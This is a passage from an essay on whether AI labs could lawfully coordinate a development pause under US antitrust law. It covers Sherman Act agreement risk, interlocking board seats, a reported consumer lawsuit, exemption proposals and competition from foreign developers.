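A joint pause by AI labs may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the deal without hearing any justification. A joint pause may fall into this category because it is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop or sell products.

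Felstead points out that a pause works better if the labs make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but that these steps also prove an agreement exists. Arguing that the pause was for safety may not help. An engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense. A court might be more lenient with AI labs, since the people at risk aren't parties to the transaction, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

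The labs already face an antitrust suit, filed in September by four consumers who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the complaint alleges harm to paying subscribers.

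A board that delays a model based on its own company's evidence faces much less antitrust risk than one that coordinates the delay with other labs, because a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The board's minutes should record the evidence behind its decision. If a director phones a counterpart at another lab to ask whether it would pause too, an otherwise lawful delay could become evidence of a conspiracy.

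The Clayton Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, unless little of their business competes. Paul Christiano, for example, could not join the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic to make sure that they slowed down together. Antitrust officials have argued that an organization can also break this rule by placing different people on rival boards to act for it. A trust or public commission that appointed directors at several labs would therefore need legal advice and perhaps an exemption from Congress. Board observers are not directors, but an observer who passed one lab's plans to another could help create an agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits.

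A regulator or an outside evaluator such as METR can compare labs more safely, because it can warn each board privately without revealing other labs' release dates.

How far to relax antitrust law is disputed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one for safety. He gives joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources as examples of useful cooperation. For pauses, he considers a statute the cleanest solution, since labs that obey a legal order to stop are not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. The narrow approach seems right, because companies could easily disguise a deal to protect prices as a safety measure.

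### Labs without such boards, and labs abroad

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not known to have directors chosen by a nonprofit or trust to oversee AI safety. If the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down, those three companies would still be free to continue. A law could require every lab to have public-interest directors, but it would be simpler to impose the same safety duties on every company and let each decide how its board will meet them.

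Foreign developers limit what even a US law can do, though less than some opponents of a slowdown suggest. Suppose again that each leading American lab is one month ahead of the next and that the best free models, many of them Chinese, are three months behind. A lab acting alone can pause for a month before it loses its lead, while all the American labs acting together can pause for three. Foreign developers who learn from American models and published research might also slow down somewhat, which would allow a longer pause.

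Amodei argues that America must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also thinks America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. If that is true, competition with China is a poor reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks, though a better reason to refuse a delay of a year.

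Governments have more options than a board. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU even if its developer is based elsewhere, and the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But neither can recall a model whose weights people around the world have already downloaded. If such a model is already dangerous, a delay by one lab reduces that danger mainly when it gives people time to prepare defenses.
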